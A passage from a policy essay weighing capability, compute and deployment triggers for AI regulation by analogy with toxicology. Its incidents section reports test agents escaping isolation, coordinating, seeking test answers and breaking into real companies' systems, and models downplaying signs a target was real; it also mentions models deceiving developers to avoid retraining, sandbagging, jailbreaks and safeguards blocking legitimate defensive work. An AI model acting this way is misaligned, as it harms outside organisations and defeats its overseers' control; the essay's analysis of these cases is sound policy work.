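RFdiffusion, a rival program, solved 48 per cent. The largest ESM3 looked much weaker than RFdiffusion before fine-tuning but was clearly stronger afterwards. Fine-tuning also widened the gap between the largest and smallest ESM3 models from 12 percentage points to 47, so anyone who had tested only the untuned models would have concluded that size matters little.

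Bad elicitation can hide an ability almost completely, so a low score is evidence of low ability only if the testers know that their set-up worked. Hobbhahn and his co-authors put 33 language models through four tests, and DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model, came 31st because it kept using up its allowance of text before it submitted an answer. They reported this problem, but another model in their table, QwQ-32B-Preview, probably had a similar one. It scored 2.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, where each question has ten possible answers and guessing would give about 10 per cent.

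A model's capability also depends on how much computing time it gets when it is used. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better on many tasks when it is given longer to work through a problem before answering. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who likened the gain to a 100,000-fold improvement in the efficiency of the underlying methods. OpenAI has a commercial interest in that claim, but other leading developers soon copied the approach.

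Capability belongs at least partly to the model, because an app can elicit only what its model is able to produce. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) proposes that the model consists of the trained parameters and their architecture, while the system adds everything else, including the interface. The paper discusses a Chinese court case in which the developers of a chat app, AlienChat, were convicted of producing obscene material. The court blamed them rather than the maker of the underlying model because components of the app had elicited the content. That may be a fair way to assign guilt, but the content also depended on the model's capability, since the same components around a much weaker model would have produced incoherent text.

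Toxicity also depends on the test. A substance may harm rats but not people, or a foetus but not its mother, and some animal tests missed the harm thalidomide does before birth. Toxicologists therefore report the species, the dose and the length of the study. AI testers can likewise report the share of tasks a model solves with a given set of tools and amount of computing time. Capability reported with these conditions is intrinsic enough to regulate.

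Testing guidelines specify how high a dose a toxicologist should try, but no one knows the most that a model can do. Better scaffolding may get more out of the same parameters next year. A capability test therefore gives a lower limit on what the model can do, and a regulator who treats the result as the model's full ability will tend to underestimate the hazard.

### Able to and inclined to

*Propensity* is what a model tends to do, as opposed to what it can do. One model may be able to write excellent malicious software but refuse nearly every request for it, while another may write it badly but never refuse. Toxicologists don't need this distinction because poisons don't have behavioral tendencies.

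Vanschoren (2025), in *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, argues that regulators should measure both a model's capability and its propensity, meaning how it tends to behave. High capability does not always mean high risk, and a model far less capable than the leading ones may still be prone to help with a cyberattack. How much propensity matters depends on the source of the harm. If the concern is criminal misuse, capability is the better guide, because a tendency to refuse protects people only until a criminal gets round it. Propensity is central when the concern is that the model itself will deceive or sabotage, since even a highly capable model does no harm of this kind if it has no tendency to act that way.

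Propensity is also less stable than capability. A developer can change how a model tends to behave with a modest amount of extra training, and a customer can sometimes do so with a paragraph of instructions. Giving a model an ability it lacks usually takes more work. A law that treated propensity as an inherent hazard would classify models by something that may change with the next update.

### Where the comparison with chemicals breaks down

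Models change after release. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that manufacturers do not normally make a drug riskier after shipping it. An AI developer can alter a model while millions of people are using it, customers can fine-tune it, and anyone can retrain an open-weight model. This considerably weakens the comparison with chemicals, because a capability test applies only to the version tested, while a finding that a substance causes cancer applies to every batch for decades.

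Chemicals can change too. The liver turns methanol into formic acid, which can blind people, so a toxicologist has to take that conversion into account. An assessment of a model should likewise cover what the model can readily become. This includes the changes the developer allows if the model runs only on the developer's computers, and anything a competent stranger can do with the parameters if the model is open-weight.

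Chemicals, like AI models, can be deliberately misused. Farmers spread ammonium nitrate on their fields and terrorists have made bombs from it, so many governments control who may buy it. The idea of hazard still applies when people misuse a product, but misuse makes exposure, and therefore risk, harder to estimate. An assessor can work out roughly how much river water a weekend visitor swallows, because visitors aren't trying to swallow as much as possible. An attacker, however, looks for the prompt, the tools and the version of the model that help most. The best performance that testers can elicit is therefore a much better guide to what an attacker could do than average use is.

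The comparison with chemicals is weakest for harm from a model's own actions, which has no counterpart in chemistry. Toxicologists can separate hazard from exposure because a carcinogen can't get out of a sealed drum by itself. A model that is good at breaking into computers might gain access that nobody gave it, so its capability could increase its exposure. A model might also recognize a test and behave differently, which a chemical can't do. Ball and Ramakrishnan cite experiments suggesting that a sophisticated model may deceive its developers to avoid having its goals trained out of it.

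AI also has no single measure of dose. Computing time at use comes closest, since performance tends to rise with it and a tester could plot the curve. But harm may also grow with the number of users, requests or copies, and no unit like milligrams per kilogram combines these. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether hundreds of small models working in parallel are less dangerous than one large model merely because each took less computing to train. Without a common measure of dose, regulators cannot set a reference dose for AI or calculate the kind of risk quotient the EPA uses. They could still use hazard classes. Regulators classify carcinogens without first settling on a safe dose, and could treat models that give serious help with biological weapons in the same way.

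Testing AI models one at a time can miss dangers that arise when they are combined. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with a highly capable agent that has no non-public knowledge of how to create biological threats and a much weaker model that has some. Together they might be dangerous, although neither is alone. People who study mixtures of hormone disruptors have long made the same complaint about testing one substance at a time.

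### Counting the arithmetic

Capability tests are slow, depend on the testers' skill, and can only be run once a model exists. Most legislators looking for a simpler measure have therefore chosen training compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the usual reasons: large training runs need conspicuous buildings full of chips, governments can restrict access to the chips, and the computing operations can be counted.

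A common approximation gives the total for a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or part of a word. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Take a model with 100 billion parameters and 16.7 trillion tokens of training text:

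6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1.67 × 10^13) ≈ 1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. The formula also works well for the largest ESM3. It has 98.5 billion parameters and trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens, which gives 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP, and Hayes reports 1.07 × 10^24. (Some models use only part of their parameters for each token, and for these only the active part counts.)

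The formula does not account for what the model learned, since a trillion tokens of good textbooks count the same as a trillion tokens of spam. Hobbhahn and his co-authors use this point to argue for measuring capability directly.

### The trouble with o1-mini

Ball and Ramakrishnan's main example is a California bill, SB 1047, which would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. The governor vetoed it in September 2024. Supporters chose the threshold as a rough way to cover the generation after GPT-4, which many people expected to be much larger. No research had shown that models become especially dangerous at that threshold.

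In the same month OpenAI released o1-mini, a far smaller version of o1 that still beat many of the leading models of the time at mathematics and programming. Research from Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, suggested that it had about 100 billion parameters, though Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that this could be wrong. If it is right, o1-mini was probably far below the bill's threshold of 10^26. By the formula, a model of that size would have to train on about 167 trillion tokens to reach that threshold, ten times as many as in the example above. o1-mini might well have come close to the EU's threshold of 10^25.

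The case shows that a model below a compute threshold can outperform models that took more computing to train. It does not show that o1-mini was dangerous, and Ball and Ramakrishnan say only that small models of this kind may have "somewhat dangerous capabilities". But their wider argument is sound. Compute thresholds make most sense if training compute largely determines what a model can do, and o1-mini owed much of its ability to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and to the time it spent reasoning before it answered.

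They also doubt that regulators can define training compute well enough to enforce a limit. Developers use models to write training data for other models, and it is unclear whether that compute should count. Training runs fail and restart from an earlier point, which repeats some of the work. A future model may keep learning while people use it, in which case all its use might count as training. A model above the limit might also discover a better design for a model below it. States could settle these questions but may do so differently, and a developer near the limit would have good reason to prefer the answer that keeps it below.

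Part of the objection rests on a narrow definition of "training compute", which Ball and Ramakrishnan use to mean the computing done before reinforcement learning and other later stages. The EU's AI Act refers to the cumulative amount used for training, so a regulator can include the later stages. In mid-2025 observers estimated that these made up 10 to 20 per cent of the total, up from about 1 per cent when legislators first proposed compute thresholds. Including them helps only partly, because reinforcement learning can improve a model greatly with relatively little computing. Counting thinking time as well would not be simple, since it depends on the customer.

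*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists other ways researchers have identified to stay below the compute threshold. A developer can fine-tune a smaller existing model, reuse parts of other models, or expand an already trained model. Each method builds on computing that someone else may have paid for.

### A filter that works before there is a model

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly accept these criticisms but say the thresholds are only a first filter. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) advises against using compute alone, because it doesn't reflect how a model is distributed and used. The report recommends that legislators who do use compute treat it as an easy way to find developers who deserve a closer look. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, and the company that runs the data centre may be able to check the figure.

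The best argument for a compute threshold is timing. A planned training run can trigger an assessment before it begins, as *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes, whereas a capability test has to wait until there is a model to test. By then the developer has paid for the training, and the model may already be a target for theft. Ball and Ramakrishnan themselves supply another argument. If the law applied only once a developer found a dangerous capability, developers would have a reason not to look for one, which a compute threshold does not give them.

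Even as a filter, compute works only under certain conditions, and *The Closing Window* (2026) names two for agreements to restrain advanced AI. Training a powerful model must require large, monitored clusters of chips, and models below the compute threshold must stay harmless. Developers may undermine the first condition by spreading a training run over many small sites. Better algorithms may undermine the second, because the same amount of compute produces a more capable model each year.

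A fixed compute line therefore catches more ordinary models as computing gets cheaper and misses more of the capable ones as algorithms improve. Raising the line relieves the makers of ordinary models but misses even more of the capable ones, and lowering it does the reverse. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests using capability tests to adjust the line over time. This is sensible, but the line would then be only as reliable as the tests. Researchers still disagree about compute lines. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) finds that some support well-designed ones, others would drop them, and others would use them only alongside a measure closer to the risk.

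### Scoring the ability itself

Under the AI Act, a model has high-impact capabilities if it is at least as capable as the most advanced models. Hobbhahn and his co-authors propose identifying such models with a basket of benchmarks, standard tests that anyone can run. Their worked example uses four: MMLU-Pro, GPQA-diamond (very hard science questions), the hardest level of MATH (a mathematics test), and HumanEval (a programming test). A full version would add tasks in which the model works as an agent on real software. They wrote the proposal for the European Commission's research service, but it does not represent the Commission's views.

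They combine the scores by principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the weighting along which the models differ most. In their data, this single dimension accounted for 69 per cent of the variation among the models, so a model that does well on one test usually does well on the others. With each test scored from 0 to 1, the formula is:

score = 2.60 × MMLU-Pro + 3.27 × GPQA-diamond + 2.30 × MATH + 1.98 × HumanEval − 5.25

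A regulator then picks a reference model, and any model that scores at least as high counts as having high-impact capabilities. The paper uses GPT-4o as an example reference model. The table gives some of the paper's results from February 2025.

| Model | MMLU-Pro | GPQA-diamond | MATH | HumanEval | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 3.11 |
| o1-mini | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 2.53 |
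| GPT-4o (reference) | 0.74 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Mistral Large | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.23 | −2.66 |

The method easily catches o1-mini, which came third of the 33 models, and this is an advantage over SB 1047's compute threshold. DeepSeek-R1 shows the corresponding weakness. To save money, the authors would excuse any model that scores below 65 per cent on MMLU-Pro from the remaining tests. On these figures, R1 would have been excused because a fault in the set-up lowered its score. The authors say that a real version would have to be far more rigorous.

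They also foresee that a developer might cheat by training a model to do badly on the chosen tests or by running the tests carelessly. They answer that customers read these scores too, so a poor result reduces sales, and that if the regulator gets a better result with the same method, the regulator's result should count. For the agent tasks, they do not ask for the best possible scaffolding because they only want to rank models. That is reasonable for ranking, but it would be a mistake to use the same scores to judge what a determined attacker could achieve.

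Hobbhahn and his co-authors would update the tests and the reference model every six months, because models improve and old tests stop distinguishing between them (o3-mini already scored 97 per cent on HumanEval). Under the Act's definition, a model could then lose its high-impact status without having changed, whereas a substance remains a carcinogen even when chemists discover a stronger one. The score measures a model's distance from the leaders, and a model that falls behind can do just as much harm as before, unless society's defences have improved in the meantime.

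General ability is in any case an indirect sign of danger, which is why Vanschoren would add safety benchmarks. These test directly whether a model gives harmful answers or behaves in harmful ways. All models would take cheap tests first, and only the more capable ones, or those meant for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would go on to expensive tests for particular dangers. (Vanschoren is also a co-author of the general benchmark proposal, so the two were meant to fit together.)

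By Vanschoren's own account, the safety benchmarks of 2025 were not ready for this. One survey counted 144 sets of safety tests, but many covered only a narrow topic, and some contained questions written by AI models, which can be unreliable. Tests of manipulation and loss of control were at an early stage. A fixed list of questions can miss dangers its writers didn't foresee, and skilled attackers can find ways round safeguards that pass it. He therefore also wants human experts to attack the models.

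The category also mixes measures of ability with measures of propensity. Vanschoren's list for loss of control includes METR's measure of how long a task an AI agent can complete with 50 per cent reliability. This measures ability, and a high result doesn't mean that the model is inclined to escape anyone's control. A test of refusals measures propensity, but passing it is weak evidence of how an open-weight model will behave after somebody has retrained it to stop refusing. Regulators who combine such results into one safety score will not know whether it reflects ability or propensity.

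### A model that both measures miss

ESM3 is a useful test because neither measure was designed with it in mind. A user gives it part of a protein's sequence, shape or function, and it fills in the rest. EvolutionaryScale's paper *ESM3* describes how the company used the model to create a fluorescent protein whose sequence is only 58 per cent similar to the closest known one. The same ability might help someone design a more dangerous pathogen. Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They cite other researchers who think such tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger, and their own assessment relies on the model's documentation and their judgement, without experiments, so it is best seen as a reason to check the model.

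The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP would not trigger a check of ESM3, whose largest version took about a ninth of that compute. Qureshi and colleagues mistakenly attribute the largest version's figure to the smallest, which is open-weight. By Hayes's figures, a model of that size and length of training would take about 2.7 × 10^21 FLOP, some 400 times less. The error matters because the small version is the one that an attacker could download and alter. A lower threshold for biological models could catch the largest ESM3, but it would have to be very low to catch the open one.

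The benchmark basket does no better, because ESM3 has no meaningful score on any of its four tests. The model does not take questions in English or write computer programs. Hobbhahn and his co-authors accept that a basket covers only the abilities it tests, and say that coding tests would be useless for assessing biological abilities.

ESM3 also provides unusually direct evidence that models trained with the same amount of compute can differ in hazard. Before training the open version, the company removed data on viruses and some proteins from organisms on a US government list of dangerous agents, according to EvolutionaryScale's *Model Card for esm3-sm-open-v1*. Hayes compares this version with one trained with the same amount of compute but without the filtering. The filtered model was much worse at predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, and about as good at most other tasks. A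 regulator who counted only FLOP could not distinguish the two, though they differed in the ability that matters most for biological weapons. Since the parameters are public, someone with the missing data might be able to restore some of that ability by fine-tuning, which could be confirmed only by testing the ability before and after.

### Lines that somebody has to draw

The debate over potency limits for endocrine disruptors was partly about whether such a limit would be arbitrary. Setting limits on AI models involves at least as many choices.

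| Type of limit | What it measures | What somebody has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Potency | The dose that produces a given effect | The effect, the point on the curve, the limit |
| Training compute | The arithmetic used in training | Which operations count, the limit |
| Benchmark score | Success on selected tests | The tests, how to run and weight them, the reference model |

Compute is a less direct measure of an effect than a potency figure is, as the filtered ESM3 shows, and people disagree widely about where to set a limit. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements, four of which would forbid training above a set amount of compute. Their limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP, a factor of a thousand. The proposals' different aims explain some of the spread, but nobody could derive any of these limits from a known level of harm.

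Benchmark limits are just as hard to apply to models near the cutoff, though they look more scientific. Mistral Large scored 0.05 below GPT-4o. A gain of less than two percentage points on the science questions would have made them equal, and rerunning the test might have produced that gain.

Such lines can still be useful. EU chemicals law requires more safety data from companies that make or import more of a substance, with one of the steps at 1,000 tonnes a year. A substance does not become more toxic at that point, but the line works because large quantities usually deserve more attention than small ones, companies know in advance which requirements apply to them, and those just above the line only have to do some extra testing.

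A compute threshold can work for the same reasons, provided that crossing it leads to an assessment. If a harmless model falls just above the threshold, its developer spends some time and money on the assessment. Missing a dangerous model below the threshold is more serious because nobody may notice, so regulators also need a way to require assessments of small models such as o1-mini and specialised ones such as ESM3. The potency proposal would instead have used its threshold to decide which substances escaped a ban. A compute limit on training itself would be more drastic still, because a developer whose harmless model needed slightly more compute than the limit would have no test to prove that the model was harmless.

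## The case for regulating by capability

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) made an early case for basing legal duties on what a model can do. Some of its 24 authors were from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, companies that the proposed rules would cover. The paper defines "frontier" models as highly capable general-purpose models that could have abilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The authors did not think any model in use in 2023 had such abilities, but they wanted the rules to cover models that *could* have them, because most of the precautions they proposed come before anyone knows whether a model does.

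Most AI rules at the time applied to sensitive settings such as law enforcement. Anderljung and his co-authors thought these rules valuable but expected them to miss some of the worst harms, for three reasons. Dangerous abilities can appear without the developer noticing, safeguards on a model in wide use can fail, and models spread quickly through publication, theft and imitation. With the evidence of the years since, the argument now has five premises:

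1. Nobody can list the uses of a general-purpose model in advance.
2. Nobody can undo some releases.
3. A model can do harm before its developer has deployed any product.
4. The developer can prevent harm more cheaply than thousands of users can, and knows more.
5. Where the harm could be catastrophic, waiting for evidence from use costs too much.

### Uses that nobody can list

The maker of a general-purpose model cannot list its uses the way a pesticide maker can list the crops its product is for, because users keep finding abilities that the developer missed. Anderljung and colleagues mention that people made language models much better at solving problems simply by telling them to reason step by step. In *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) add that models have so many different uses that it is very difficult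 to design tests for every way they might fail. Researchers have got past models' safety training just by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

Anderljung and his co-authors also say that particular skills can appear suddenly as models grow, though they admit this is disputed. A skill that improves smoothly will also surprise a developer who never tests for it, so the premise doesn't depend on this claim.

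One objection is that the law does not need a list of uses, since fraud and murder are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) distinguishes punishing misuse afterwards under existing law from making companies follow special rules before anyone has done harm. People call both regulating use, but in practice many use-based schemes are of the second kind. Punishment afterwards is adequate for harms that a society can absorb and offenders it can catch, but terrorists and hostile governments are hard to deter. Special rules for particular uses still require a list of uses, so they have the original problem.

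A more awkward objection for supporters of regulating by capability is that if nobody can list a model's uses, as they argue, nobody can list all the abilities to test for either. Anderljung and colleagues concede that exhaustive testing is nearly impossible, and that the harm in a model's output may depend almost entirely on context the developer cannot see. For example, the same copywriting skill can be used for a company newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

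The best reply from supporters of regulating by capability is that a regulator can start from a short list of very severe harms, such as biological attacks and major cyberattacks, and test for the abilities that would lead to them. I see nothing wrong with this, but it narrows their premise considerably.

This argument supports capability tests for a few extreme dangers, but not for biased hiring or bad medical advice, where the danger depends mainly on where the model is used. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes a layered arrangement in which frontier rules cover harms that only the most advanced models can cause and sector regulators handle the rest. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a paper on British policy, likewise recommends that rules for frontier models complement rules on use.

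### Releases that nobody can recall

In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its language model LLaMA. Anderljung and colleagues report that users had posted the weights on several websites within a week. Sites can delete such files, which stops casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can pass it on. A developer can correct a fault in a hosted model for everyone at once, but cannot make anyone install a correction to an open-weight model.

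Safeguards offer little protection after such a release. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites researchers who undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model for less than $200 in computing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore calls for testing the worst case before release, including what the model can do after someone deliberately retrains it for harm.

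Stealing a model's weights would have the same effect as publishing them. Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the best-equipped attackers.

But open weights also let researchers examine models, speakers of minority languages adapt them, and firms keep sensitive data on their own machines. In 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, and recommended monitoring instead.

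One example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), its staff first asked leading commercial models to analyse the attack's record of more than 17,000 events. The providers' safeguards could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so they blocked the requests. The staff then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and finished in hours what would usually take days. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in open models, but the safeguards did obstruct legitimate defensive work. The company also said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

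Defenders of the premise can accept all these benefits and still argue for testing models before publishing them, because a developer can publish a withheld model later but cannot take back a published one. That is a good reason, but it applies only to models whose abilities might be dangerous, and its strength depends on how much a release would add to what attackers already have. Bengio and colleagues estimated in February 2026 that the best open-weight models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. Holding one model back may therefore only delay attackers from getting similar abilities, though a year could still be long enough to repair a lot of vulnerable software.

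The absence of catastrophic misuse so far is some evidence that the models already published are safe, but very weak evidence that more capable ones are. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) goes slightly too far in saying that this absence "should not be mistaken for evidence of safety".

Publishing a model's weights is a decision about exposure, as toxicologists use the term. Capability matters because someone must decide whether to allow that exposure before there is any record of its effects.

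### Harm before there is a product

A law that takes effect when a product goes on sale is adequate only if nothing serious happens earlier. The attack on Hugging Face came from models that OpenAI was testing, and the main one was never meant for release.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes what happened when the company tested how well several models could exploit software flaws, using fewer safeguards than its public products have. The models were supposed to work in isolation and without internet access, but they found ways round both restrictions, exchanged messages, and searched other companies' systems for the test answers. They rarely gave up, even on tasks that seemed impossible. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93 per cent came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

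Between 10 and 13 July, the agents ran their own commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained credentials for internal systems and a limited amount of private data. OpenAI did not link its models to the attack until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made it public. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that an outside review by METR found that about 700 agents took part in the attack and about 1,200 exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. The known damage was modest. Hugging Face found no sign that anyone had altered its public models or datasets, and OpenAI said that its customers' data was unaffected.

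OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which Anthropic's Claude models had entered real organisations' systems during tests. In September Anthropic added a fourth case, from January.

| Model | What it did | When signs appeared that the target was real |
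|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a company that shared its name with the fictional target, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data | Recognised that the company was real and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, and entered a security company's database | Kept stating that it was in a simulation |
| Internal research model | Broke into another company's online application | Eventually concluded that the target was real and stopped |
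| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic had not yet analysed this case in depth |

The obvious objection is that careless testing caused the harm. Anthropic had told its models that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration left the connection open. Anthropic took roughly this view in its first report, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that one outside partner had built all four tests, and treats the incidents as a supplier problem rather than four separate model failures.

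Anthropic withdrew part of its initial interpretation in September. After closer study, it judged that the models had played down evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It still believed that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents. Both judgements can be right, since an accident may require both poor isolation and a reckless model.

Misconfiguration is a weaker explanation of the other cases. OpenAI had set up imperfect barriers, and its models got through them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online after the testers had deliberately given it internet access. In Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, the security specialist Joshua Saxe called OpenAI's kind of testing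 "totally normal" and said the models had become capable enough for a failed test to affect real systems. But he also thought OpenAI should have planned better, and Stephen Casper of Harvard told the magazine that the test appeared to be neither well isolated nor well monitored.

Harm also depends on how a model tends to behave and on the safeguards around it, not only on its capability. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, that model took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The difference lies in how the models tend to behave. OpenAI found that the instructions and software around ChatGPT could reduce its models' tendency to break into infrastructure during such tests more than a hundredfold. It also found that its current monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the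 break-in at Hugging Face.

These results support regulating by exposure, because safeguards evidently matter a great deal. But a law that takes effect only when a product launches would still not cover internal testing. A risk-based law could cover internal testing by counting it as a use, but many proposals don't. For instance, a US bill introduced that July would require reports of serious incidents only when they happen outside structured testing, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.

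### What the developer knows

Developers know what data they trained a model on, what went wrong during training and how the model did on internal tests. Bengio and colleagues note that much of this never becomes public. Outsiders cannot easily reproduce the work, because training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. One developer's model may also be used in applications for medicine, finance and education, so fixing a flaw in the model can replace thousands of separate fixes in those applications.

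The Anthropic incidents illustrate this advantage. Neither of the first two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed the intrusion. Anthropic found it by searching its own records, and later extended the search to about 481 million transcripts, which no victim or customer could have done. Some remedies would have been simple. Anthropic thought one of its models would probably have stayed off the internet if the instructions had clearly stated which systems were part of the exercise.

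But developers don't know the settings in which people use their models, whereas a deployer such as a hospital does. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which models that did well on standard medical tests still gave some unsafe or ambiguous answers in a set of more than 300,000 real exchanges. Some harms appear only in use, and the hospital may see them first. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025), which models the relations between developers and the firms that adapt their AI, warns that penalizing any one party may disturb the arrangement between them.

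The sensible reply is to divide the work between developers and deployers. A developer can test for dangerous abilities and protect the weights, while a hospital can check the answers its patients receive. With open-weight models, the developer's advantage largely ends at publication because it can no longer see who uses the model or how, so its duties before publication are more important.

Knowledge also does little good if the company fails to act on it. In late May, six weeks before the attack, an OpenAI team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet, but the leaders who handled a related security problem in early July did not understand what was happening. According to a Financial Times report cited by The Stack, OpenAI had been warned that its approach to training could lead to such an incident. A developer that delays can fall behind its competitors, while outsiders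 bear much of the harm when something goes wrong. So the premise supports a legal duty better than it supports trusting the companies.

It also supports outside checks. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing a detailed account and commissioning an independent one. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company asked the investigators to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. That period excludes the warning signs in May.

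Regulating only a handful of rich companies means that few bear the burden, but it may still slow those companies down or drive them away. *From Turing to Tomorrow* treats this as a serious concern for Britain, whose market is small enough for a developer to abandon. It replies that most of the economic gain from AI will probably come from using models rather than making them, and that the concern is a reason to write the rules carefully. This reply is incomplete, because British firms cannot use a model whose developer has left the British market. Duties that developers already meet elsewhere would carry less of this risk.

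### Why not wait for evidence?

Regulators usually learn from accidents. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which models improve quickly but evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so acting early may entrench useless rules and acting late may leave people unprotected. One premise of the case for regulating by capability is that acting late is the worse mistake when the harms would be catastrophic. Some lawyers, including Druzin, Boute and Ramsden in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), go further and argue that international law already obliges states to act despite the uncertainty.

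A little arithmetic shows why waiting teaches so little about rare disasters. Suppose that a certain kind of model has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year. The chance of ten quiet years is

0.99^10 ≈ 0.90

If the yearly chance is only 0.1 per cent, the chance of ten quiet years is about 0.99. A quiet decade is likely in both cases, so it hardly helps anyone decide which is true, though one danger is ten times the other. (The figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.)

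Evidence from use is still worth having. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4.6 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe through its own misaligned actions, and agreed that the risk was very low. It said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. Anderljung and colleagues also say that releasing models to small groups of users first has been one of the main ways to learn what the models can do. A rule that kept every model in the laboratory until someone had proved it safe would prevent developers from gathering much of the evidence needed to prove it.

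However, an early version of Opus 4.6 was the model in Anthropic's fourth incident. It broke into outside systems in January 2026, before METR's review, but Anthropic did not discover this until August. The break-in happened in a test, not in public use, so it does not contradict what METR wrote. It does show that a model may have a clean record only because nobody has looked for incidents.

The mere possibility of catastrophe cannot justify every precaution, because it would then justify banning almost every new technology, including some that prevent catastrophes. How much precaution is reasonable depends on how burdensome it is and whether a government can drop it later. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons. They released the models with additional safeguards, which cost them much less than withholding the models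 would have, and which they could relax if better tests indicated that the risk was low.

### From the premises to legal duties

The five premises lead fairly directly to three duties. Developers should test advanced models for a short list of dangerous abilities, because people who want to misuse the models can do so before a regulator has listed the uses. They should secure the models during and after testing, because theft is irreversible and tests can go wrong. They should also report what they find, including accidents, because outsiders cannot find it for themselves. Anderljung and colleagues proposed similar duties, and added that outside experts should examine the models and a public authority should be able to enforce the standards. They also considered requiring licences, and warned against overregulation.

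To justify a ban, its supporters must also show that no available safeguard would make the danger acceptable, and that the harm avoided would outweigh the benefits lost. None of the five premises establishes either point. OpenAI's hundredfold reduction suggests that safeguards can sometimes be very effective for a model that runs only on its developer's computers. Anderljung and colleagues would base the decision on test results, with outcomes ranging from unrestricted release to no release, and they expected release with safeguards to be appropriate in many cases.

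The argument comes closest to supporting a ban when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that has shown a seriously dangerous ability, because neither safeguards nor a recall would work once the weights are public. Even then, the restriction would apply only to publication, and the developer could still offer the model through its own servers.

A capability trigger also suits some aims better than others. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* recommends matching the trigger to the purpose of the rule. Test results are a sensible trigger if the aim is to discourage misuse of a dangerous capability. If lawmakers fear that too many businesses depend on one model, the number of commercial users is a better trigger than test results.

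Security duties have to begin before a model is tested. OpenAI and Anthropic ran tests to find out what the models could do, and the models got out through those tests. A law that required strong isolation only after a model had failed a capability test would have applied too late in both cases. The first security duties therefore have to rest on a forecast of the model's abilities, based for example on planned training compute or the previous model's abilities. Developers can relax security if the tests find nothing alarming.

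## The case for regulating by deployment risk

Very little that a general-purpose model produces is harmful in itself, so supporters of regulating deployment argue that legal duties should depend on how people use models. They also argue that only the harm a model adds should count, that defenders need capable models as much as attackers do, that existing law already covers many uses, and that capability rules burden the makers of harmless models. A legislator could accept some of these claims and reject others.

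### The same email, honest or fraudulent

The best-known case for looking at context is *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare trying to make a model that nobody can misuse to trying to make a computer that nobody can misuse.

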